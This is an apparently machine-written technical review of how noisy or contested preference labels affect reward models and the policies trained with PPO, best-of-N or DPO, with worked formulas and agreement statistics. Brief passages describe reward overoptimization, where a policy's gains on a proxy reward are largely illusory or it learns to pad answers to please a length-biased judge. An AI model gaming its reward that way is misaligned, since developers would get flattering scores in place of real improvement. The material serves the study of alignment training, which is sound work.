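# How preference label noise and quality affect reward models and the policies trained on them

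## From preference labels to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using comparisons between possible answers. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these pairs so that it can give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to write responses that score well.

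*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference training handles qualities that no program can check, such as tone and subtle differences in what people like. The labels come from people or, in many public datasets, from another language model, and both make mistakes. The label noise rate, ε, is the share of preference pairs whose label disagrees with a reference judgement. Lowering it costs money because it takes better annotators or more time per pair. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how training turns labels into a policy.

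### One preference pair from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yielded every possible pair, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave thirty-six. Errors can therefore come in clusters, because a labeller who badly misjudges one response out of nine may mislabel as many as eight pairs.

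In one example preference pair, the prompt asks why bread dough has to rest. Response A gives the right reason in two sentences, and response B is longer and partly wrong. The annotator picks A, and the label records that choice but not how close it was.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

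P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.1, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 75%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

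The assumption also makes it harder to define a wrong label. If A has a 75% chance of being chosen, annotators will choose B one time in four even if they are all paying attention. A label for B then contradicts the order of the scores, but it may not be a mistake.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a next word. Training adjusts its weights to make this loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

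loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the chosen response scores 1.1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.29. If the annotator had clicked B by mistake, the loss would be 1.39, and the training step would push the two scores in the wrong direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. As in any regression, other pairs can outweigh a single mistaken label.

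Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but developers can then fine-tune the policy on the responses they keep, a procedure Lambert describes as rejection sampling.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy's weights directly. In each round, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the policy learned from their annotators at this stage through the reward model's scores.

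PPO usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is used because of distribution shift. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less trustworthy. How far the policy drifts depends on the method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note that under best-of-N the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so even N = 1,000 moves the policy by about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence). Under reinforcement learning without the penalty, they found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A reward model that is reliable under best-of-N may therefore still fail under PPO.

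### DPO, which skips the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They start from the same goal as PPO, a high average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, where β sets how strongly the penalty counts. This problem has a known exact solution:

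π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The prompt is x, the response is y, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) is expensive, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also run backwards, from policy to score:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores:

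loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of response A by 4 and lowered that of B by 7. The implied score difference is 0.1 × (4 + 7) = 1.1, so the implied preference for A is again 75%.

DPO takes little compute and is widely used. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on machine-made labels. It also performs nearly as well as PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on the same five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks.

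DPO experiments, however, show only how label quality affects the policy, not how it affects a separate reward model, because DPO doesn't train one. If cleaner labels don't improve the policy, the model may have learned nothing new about which response is preferable, or it may have learned this without changing what it writes. Researchers can measure how often the implied scores rank held-out pairs correctly, but those scores come from the policy itself. Standard DPO also doesn't score fresh responses during training, which is the step where distribution shift causes harm in PPO.

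### What the experiments measure

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for labellers whose choices were not. The held-out labels contain errors too, so a flawless reward model would score only 80% if 20% of those labels were wrong.

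Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The reward margin is the difference between the two scores, 1.1 in the bread example. A reward model whose margin is 1.1 on every pair can have the same accuracy as one whose margin is always 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1.1 means a 75% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a margin of 0.1 means 52%. PPO uses the scores themselves, so two reward models with the same accuracy may produce quite different policies.

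Researchers usually compare policies by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response to the other's. If the judge prefers the new policy's response on 130 of 200 prompts, its win rate is 65%. The win rate depends on both the judge and the opposing policy. With OpenAI's labellers as judges, the largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% against the original GPT-3.

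Human judges are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for true human preference. This 6-billion-parameter model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the response it scored higher. The team then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. After a policy has trained against a proxy, experimenters can use the gold model to check the policy's gains without human judges. If the policy's average score rises from 0 to 3.0 according to the proxy but only from 0 to 1.1 according to the gold model, most of the apparent gain is illusory.

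### Two questions in place of one

How much better labels improve a policy depends on how far label accuracy raises reward model accuracy, and how far reward model accuracy raises policy quality. As a hypothetical example, suppose that raising label accuracy by ten points raises reward model accuracy by three points, and that each of those three points raises the policy's win rate by half a point. The ten-point improvement in the labels then raises the win rate by 1.5 points.

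In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward model error, the gap between the learned reward model and the true one, from policy regret, the performance lost by training against the learned model. They estimate this loss by comparing how much a policy's true reward rises when it is trained against each model. For example, if training against the true model raises true reward from 0 to 2.0, and the same training against the learned model raises it to 1.5, training against the learned model achieves 75% of the possible gain. They also point out that evaluating only the final policy cannot show whether a fault arose in reward learning or in policy training.

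An effect can grow or shrink between the reward model and the policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that policy optimization can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model, and the size of the increase follows from the exact solution above. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.2, the predicted preference for that response moves from 50% to 55%, a change that would be hard to notice in an accuracy figure. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the overrated response rather than the other one become e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times what they should be.

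The distinction matters for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists AI critics, debate and recursive reward modelling (in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems) among the proposed methods. Many such methods help a person judge a response, so they often affect training only through the label. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built a model that points out errors in code and gave it to contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. Their main results concern the critiques, such as how many bugs each one caught. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot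 alone by about 10 percentage points on hard multiple-choice questions, but they did not train the chatbot itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results of assisted evaluation, even before any training, promising but mixed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats good oversight and training on it as separate problems, since a model may still behave poorly outside its training distribution. A method could halve the raters' errors without improving the policy, either because the reward model had already averaged out most of those errors or because policy training did not make use of the improvement.

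### The evidence and its two stand-ins

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Some researchers measure how often annotators contradict one another or a careful reference judgement, and others derive mathematically how wrong labels should affect training. Some flip labels on purpose and retrain the reward model, and sometimes the policy as well. Others start from existing datasets and remove or correct suspect labels, or pay for more careful annotation. Others compare the policies that different reward models produce, regardless of why one reward model is more accurate than another.

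Most of this work relies on artificial noise, a gold reward model or both. Wen and colleagues used both. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes the usual way to add artificial noise, which is to swap the chosen and rejected responses with probability p. These random flips are equally likely for every pair. Real errors are more likely to be structured noise, which depends on the pair, for example on how hard it is to judge or which response is longer. The artificial noise also adds to errors already in the data. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and the experimenter flips 30% at random, the true noise rate is 38% rather than 50%, because some flips correct a wrong label.

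A gold reward model removes that uncertainty because it gives the right answer for every pair, so experimenters can choose the noise rate. Gao and colleagues set it to zero. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Of their 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. Such errors fall mostly on pairs with nearly equal gold scores, where a wrong label does the least harm, so this noise is much milder than flipping a third of all labels at random. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They tested their reward models only with best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning.

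The gold model has a weakness, since it is itself a language model trained on people's labels. Its preferences don't vary with fatigue or contradict each other, and a smaller model of the same general kind may learn them more easily than those of a crowd of people. If the gold model scores long answers higher, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to have improved.

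## How often preference labels are wrong or contested

Real preference data have no gold reward model to check them against, so researchers give the same pair of responses to two judges and count how often both choose the same one. The disagreement rate is not the label noise rate, because a disagreement doesn't show which judge was wrong, or whether either was. Published agreement rates also come from comparisons between quite different kinds of judges.

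### Who agreed with whom

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives the most detailed figures. Researchers at OpenAI hired labellers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and sometimes did the task themselves. Labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training pairs. On summaries from one model, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the labellers 77% of the time. The researchers were therefore about as inconsistent as the labellers, even though they had written the instructions. They agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same policy, and on about 80% of the easiest, where a person had written one summary. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time.

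Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while labellers who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the training labellers had passed OpenAI's screening test, so screening evidently didn't raise agreement. The test selected for other qualities, such as the ability to spot harmful outputs.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The researchers had let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had selected them for the quality of their writing rather than the quality of their labels. The figure comes from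 about 320 pairs, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample because their reward models scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 people, most of them graduate students, to compare chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. On the first turn, two of these judges agreed 81% of the time if neither called a tie, and 63% of the time if a tie counts as a third verdict. Guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them, so this 63% is further above chance than the 63% for HH-RLHF.

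Better-qualified judges don't agree much more often. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (2024) reports that specialists agreed on 72% of comparisons in mental health and 75% in dietetics. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, collected four labels per pair from native English speakers with university degrees. Their agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

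Many commonly cited noise rates are these same agreement rates subtracted from 100%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. The entries in their supporting table run from 15% to about 41%. The only entry for human labels, 19% to 37%, is 100% minus the two MT-Bench figures. It measures how often two judges disagreed, and the judges were not crowd workers, although the paper calls them that. The other entries measure how often a model disagreed with people, and either may be wrong when they disagree. GPT-4 disagreed with MT-Bench's human judges 15% to 34% of the time, reward models disagreed with human labels on 21% to 27% of Reddit summaries, and the 41% comes from an AI judge on Meta's own data.

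### From disagreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that two annotators each find it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

With q at 0.75, agreement is 0.5625 + 0.0625, or about 63%. An agreement rate of 63% therefore implies that each annotator is wrong about 25% of the time. Subtracting agreement from 100% would give 37%, which overstates the error rate because each disagreement contains only one wrong label. Solving for q gives the error rates in the table.

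| Dataset | Judges | Agreement | Implied error rate of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | two labellers | 72% | 17% |
| Reddit summaries | two researchers | 73% | 16% |
| InstructGPT | two training labellers | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT | two held-out labellers | 77.3% | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | a researcher and a crowdworker | 63% | 25% |
| MT-Bench, no ties | two judges, mostly graduate students | 81% | 11% |

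The HH-RLHF row is based on the assumption that researchers and crowdworkers are equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 34%, and if the researchers were always right, it would be 37%. The MT-Bench row makes its judges look better than they are because it excludes ties, which include many of the close calls.

The assumption that annotators err independently is more doubtful. Whether or not their mistakes are independent, two annotators' average error rate equals half their disagreement rate plus the share of pairs that both get wrong. For HH-RLHF, half the disagreement rate is 18.5%, and the other 6% of the estimate comes from assuming independence. The true share of joint mistakes could be much larger. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to check facts, and noticed that they often preferred responses containing web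 links that didn't work. If two annotators are both misled by an invented link, their shared mistake is recorded as agreement.

The agreement rate therefore sets a minimum for the average error rate but no useful maximum. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) infers from the same 63% agreement rate that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF labels are noise. That could be true only if Anthropic's researchers were wrong at least 22% of the time, more often than the crowdworkers.

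The Reddit data allow a rough check on whether labellers' errors are independent. Where three labellers had judged the same pair, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice agreed with researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single label. If each person is right 83% of the time and errs independently, a majority of three is right 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If instead 56% of the pairs were toss-ups and everyone agreed on the rest, single labels would still agree with researchers 72% of the time, but a majority vote wouldn't improve on that. So a good part of the disagreement in that dataset looks like individual slips. The check cannot detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share.

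Some researchers use a model to look for bad labels, which avoids paying for a second annotator. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to judge each HH-RLHF pair four times. In the training set, at least three of the four judgments agreed with the original label on 51,714 pairs and disagreed with it on 20,938, or 29% of the pairs that weren't tied. Another 2,368 pairs were tied. On the helpfulness test sets, again excluding ties, GPT-4 disagreed with 24% of the labels where the responses came from Anthropic's initial model, and 45% in the set collected later from models that had been through RLHF. Bai and colleagues had expected something like this, since two good responses are harder to tell apart. If the same holds elsewhere, labels become less reliable as the policy improves. However, GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and the prompt always listed the original winner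 first, so any position bias would distort the count.

Automatic estimates of label errors can also vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, on five datasets. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 48% of SHP (another human-labelled dataset) and only 6% of UltraFeedback, a large public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 17 language models. But UltraFeedback's labels agree with people only 59% to 68% of the time, according to figures cited in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets. Cleanlab probably flagged so few of them because a single AI grader makes the same mistakes consistently, which makes them hard to detect. The HH-RLHF figure may be too high. It covers 321,600 items, twice the number of training pairs, so the analysis appears to have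 treated each response separately. A good response that lost to a better one could then look like an error.

### The test set contains the same errors

Wrong labels also distort the measurement of reward model accuracy. If a reward model is truly right on a share a of the pairs, and a share ε of the test labels are wrong, it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

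A reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 70% on a test set with 25% wrong labels (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). One that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so a true improvement of ten points is measured as five. In general, the measured gain is 1 − 2ε times the true gain, where ε is the fraction of test labels that are wrong. An experiment that cleans the training labels but keeps the old test labels will therefore understate the benefit. Cleaning only the test labels raises the score without improving the reward model.

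InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers they hadn't been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. If 16% of those labels were wrong, the models' accuracy against the correct labels was about 79%, and a perfect reward model would have matched only 84% of the labels given.

This formula also assumes that the reward model's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes. A reward model that has learned the annotators' bias toward long answers will tend to be wrong on the same pairs as they are, and each shared mistake is scored as correct. If 25% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that is truly right 90% of the time could score anywhere from 65%, if it shares none of the annotators' mistakes, to 85%, if all its mistakes are also theirs.

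In one comparison in HH-RLHF, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. This suggests that reward models don't simply copy their annotators. Some of the crowdworkers' individual mistakes presumably averaged out.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

All these calculations assume that annotators have a settled opinion to report. Wu tested this with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and checks whether they object. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, participants saw the response they had chosen and were asked to give a reason. On four trials per person, they saw the other response instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice.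 Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

This does not mean that 91% of the labels were arbitrary, because participants had seen both responses when they chose. The swap came afterwards, when only one response was on the screen. Their written reasons are also evidence against arbitrary choice, since 69 described the response they had originally chosen and only 42 described the one on the screen. Another 71 were too vague to match to either response, and 18 pointed out the swap. Some participants probably noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

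The experiment does suggest that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors. A less dramatic result may matter more for label quality. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. Wu had selected pairs with fairly short responses, so the figure may not hold for HH-RLHF as a whole. (Wu tested the effect of wrong labels on reward models separately, by flipping labels on purpose.)

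Testing directly whether a person's judgments are stable requires having them judge the same thing twice, and preference datasets rarely include such repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two datasets that come close to including them. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. The same person's PRISM scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

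The team then examined 44 conflicts over identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to annotators who had no real preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, and 4 to confusion or careless reading. In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings for differently worded prompts with the same meaning were more than 30 points apart.

Differences in values between people cannot explain why one person answers the same question differently at different times. But these answers are ratings, not choices between two responses. Someone whose use of the scale drifts by 30 points from one day to the next may still pick the better of two responses every time.

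Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence of bias that averaging won't remove. Another possibility is that people who rate almost everything as very harmful have little room to be inconsistent. The filter would then mostly remove lenient annotators, making the verdicts stricter but not more correct. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

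### What a cleaner label could fix

The simplest label errors are careless ones, where an annotator skims a response, misses a mistake and would choose differently on a second look. The Reddit researchers agreed 95% of the time after discussion, which suggests that such errors are common, although one researcher may sometimes have given way to another. In MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed human judges GPT-4's verdict when it differed from theirs. The judges called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. More time or a majority vote can correct careless errors, but when most annotators miss the same problem, as with the invented links, someone has to check for it.

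Processing faults arise after the judgement, so better annotators would not prevent them. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found one in UltraFeedback by sorting the examples by score and reading them. It reported that some responses with the top overall score of 10 had highly negative written critiques. In a quick investigation, it found hundreds of such cases, and the faulty scores were already in the training data of Zephyr, a popular open model.

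Argilla then built new labels from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for different qualities, and the chosen response changed in about half of the examples. Wu attributes this to the bug, but Argilla had also changed the scoring rule, and reasonable rules can produce different winners when responses are close in quality. The bug could be fixed by correcting the data, without new annotation.

When a task is unclear, even a careful annotator may be unable to tell what the label is supposed to mean. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked crowdworkers separate questions about helpfulness and safety, and they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. For comparison, it also collected a single overall preference on responses from the first round of the project, and agreement was only 61.65%. With separate questions, the crowdworkers didn't have to decide how to weigh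 helpfulness against safety, but the developers had to do so during training. When the user's prompt is ambiguous, rewriting the annotators' instructions helps only if the new instructions specify which reading to assume.

Real disagreement about what makes a good response may be the largest category. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several human labels per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

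Three of the researchers then read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses run to 356 and 53 words. Neither choice is a mistake. Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, and errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24% of those disagreements, respectively. That is only about 5% to 6% of all pairs in either dataset. These figures exclude errors that every annotator missed. They also rely on the researchers' guesses about annotators' reasons, which are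 hard to infer because someone who prefers the shorter necklace answer may like brevity or may not have read the longer one. The researchers' classifications agreed with one another only moderately well.

Storing one preferred response per pair requires settling these disagreements. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that the common version of UltraFeedback reduces scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following to a single preference label, which amounts to a choice of values when helpfulness and safety conflict. Hiring like-minded annotators or taking a majority vote would make such labels more consistent without making them more correct.

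Keeping only the majority choice would hide annotators' disagreement from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice did not solve the problem.

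## What theory predicts when labels are flipped

A reward model trained on labels that are 25% wrong may have a different error rate on new pairs. Random flips partly cancel out, but structured noise may not cancel at all. For random flips, simple algebra shows how much of the original preference remains.

### The order survives, but the margin shrinks

Let p be the probability that annotators prefer response A to response B before any errors creep in. The dataset records A as the winner if the annotator prefers A and the label survives, or if the annotator prefers B and the label flips:

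P(A recorded as winner) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If response A beats response B with probability p, and each label is flipped with probability ε, A's win rate differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) instead of p − ½. The sign stays the same as long as ε is below one half, so the response that would have won more often still does. With p at 0.8 and ε at 0.25, A wins 65% of the time instead of 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward margin equals the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], so it falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

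*ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-resistant version of DPO, proves that DPO's ideal solution moves in exactly this way, with the predicted preference shifting by 2ε|p − ½|, or 0.15 in the example. The paper concludes that DPO is not noise-tolerant, which is true of the probabilities, but the preferred response stays the same.

The effect of a smaller margin depends on how the developer uses the scores. If every margin shrank by half, best-of-N would pick the same responses as before. A policy trained with a KL penalty would move less from its starting point, as if the developer had doubled the penalty's coefficient β, and halving β would undo the effect. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the ideal policy trained on it earns more true reward than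 the starting policy, though the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain.

Random label flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of ε, small margins shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their clean size. Large margins shrink further because flips limit how often any response can win. With 25% of labels flipped, no response can win more than 75% of the time, which caps the log-odds at 1.10. If two responses beat the same rival 95% and 99.9% of the time, their margins over it are 2.94 and 6.91 with clean labels, but 0.97 and 1.10 with noisy ones. The same happens to responses that lose this often, so the reward model can barely distinguish a bad answer from a far worse one.

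Uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose B beats D 80% of the time and D beats C 80% of the time, which puts B's score 2.77 above C's. A beats C 95% of the time, so A's score is 2.94 above C's and A should rank first. After 25% of the labels are flipped at random, each 80% step shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. B is then 1.24 above C and ranks ahead of A, which is only 0.97 above C. Preference datasets depend heavily on indirect comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response usually appears in only one pair, yet the reward model has to place all of them on a single scale.

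### The cost in data

Flips also make each label less informative. The usual measure is Fisher information, which is the squared rate at which a label's probability changes with the margin, divided by the label's variance. For a nearly even pair, random flips multiply that rate by 1 − 2ε and barely change the variance. The information is therefore multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², and a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to make up for the loss.

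| Noise rate ε | A preference of 80% becomes | A margin of 1.39 becomes | Labels needed, near-even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× |
| 16% | 70% | 0.87 | 2.2× |
| 25% | 65% | 0.62 | 4× |
| 37% | 58% | 0.31 | 15× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25× |

The 16% row matches the error rate implied by agreement among InstructGPT's training labellers. The estimates for HH-RLHF ran from 25% to 37%, depending on how much one trusts the researchers, which means needing between 4 and 15 times as many labels as with clean data. Cleaning saves the most labels in the noisiest datasets. Going from 40% noise to 25% saves 21 labels for each label that clean data would require, while going from 10% to none saves about half a label. The multiple is higher for lopsided pairs, about 5.7 instead of 4 when p is 0.8 and ε is 25%.

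*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) shows that when reward models are linear in a fixed set of features, the squared error of any fitting method must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)² as the flip probability ε approaches one half. It also gives a method whose error grows no faster. The paper studies flips that annotators add on purpose, an old survey technique that protects respondents because nobody can tell a true answer from a flipped one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flips.

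In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) instead study how often a trained model ranks new pairs wrongly. They analyse DPO and two similar methods after a limited number of training steps. In their setup, examples form two clusters in the language model's internal representation, and each cluster has a different correct response. If the clusters are tight and far apart, ranking errors stay close to zero until ε is nearly one half. With more training pairs, ε can get closer to one half before errors rise. The number of pairs needed again grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², and looser clusters require more pairs.

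Errors stay low as label noise rises because the correct labels usually still outnumber the wrong ones. If 100 similar pairs all provide evidence about the same preference and each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, the chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones is below one in a million. That chance rises to about 2% at 40% noise and about 13% at 45%. With only ten such pairs, it is about 2% at 25% noise.

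Reward model accuracy should therefore change little under moderate noise and then fall quickly as noise increases, although the margins start shrinking with the first flipped label. Im and Li's own experiments show roughly this shape. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss that noise has already compressed the scores PPO will use. The guarantee covers only training on a fixed dataset and assumes that the clean labels follow a clear pattern.

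A theorem by Aouad and colleagues gives some idea of how much of the saving in labels could reach the policy. They treat the gold reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy that knows the results of M comparisons, and may diverge from its starting point by K nats, can raise its average reward by at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

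where q is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The same ceiling applies whether the labels are noiseless or follow the Bradley-Terry model. Noise can keep the policy further below the ceiling, but the gap closes as the data and the KL budget grow.

Because of the logarithm in the formula, extra data raises the data limit surprisingly little. If removing 25% random flips is like having four times as many labels, it turns 100,000 relevant comparisons (qM) into 400,000 and raises the limit by about 5.5%. Starting from 100 relevant comparisons, the rise is 12%. The ceiling doesn't move at all where K is the smaller term, as with best-of-1,000, which uses only about 6 nats while the data limit at 100,000 comparisons is 12. This is a rough calculation about a stylized model, since real responses resemble one another and a reward model generalizes between them. Still, it suggests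 that a large increase in the effective number of labels may improve the policy only modestly.

### Three new pairs or three votes on one

The same arithmetic applies to a common budgeting decision. With money for three labels, a developer can label three new pairs once each, or ask three annotators about one pair and keep the majority choice. Take an error rate of 24.5%, the unrounded figure implied by the 63% agreement in HH-RLHF. A majority of three independent annotators is wrong when two or all three of them are:

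3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 15.1%

If a clean label on a near-even pair carries 1 unit of information, three single labels carry 3 × (1 − 0.49)² = 0.78 units, and a majority label from three votes carries (1 − 0.301)² = 0.49. Recording whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1 raises the majority label's figure only to 0.53. Under random flips, majority voting produces a cleaner but less useful dataset at every noise rate, because a majority label takes three labels to produce and never carries more information than 2.25 single labels.

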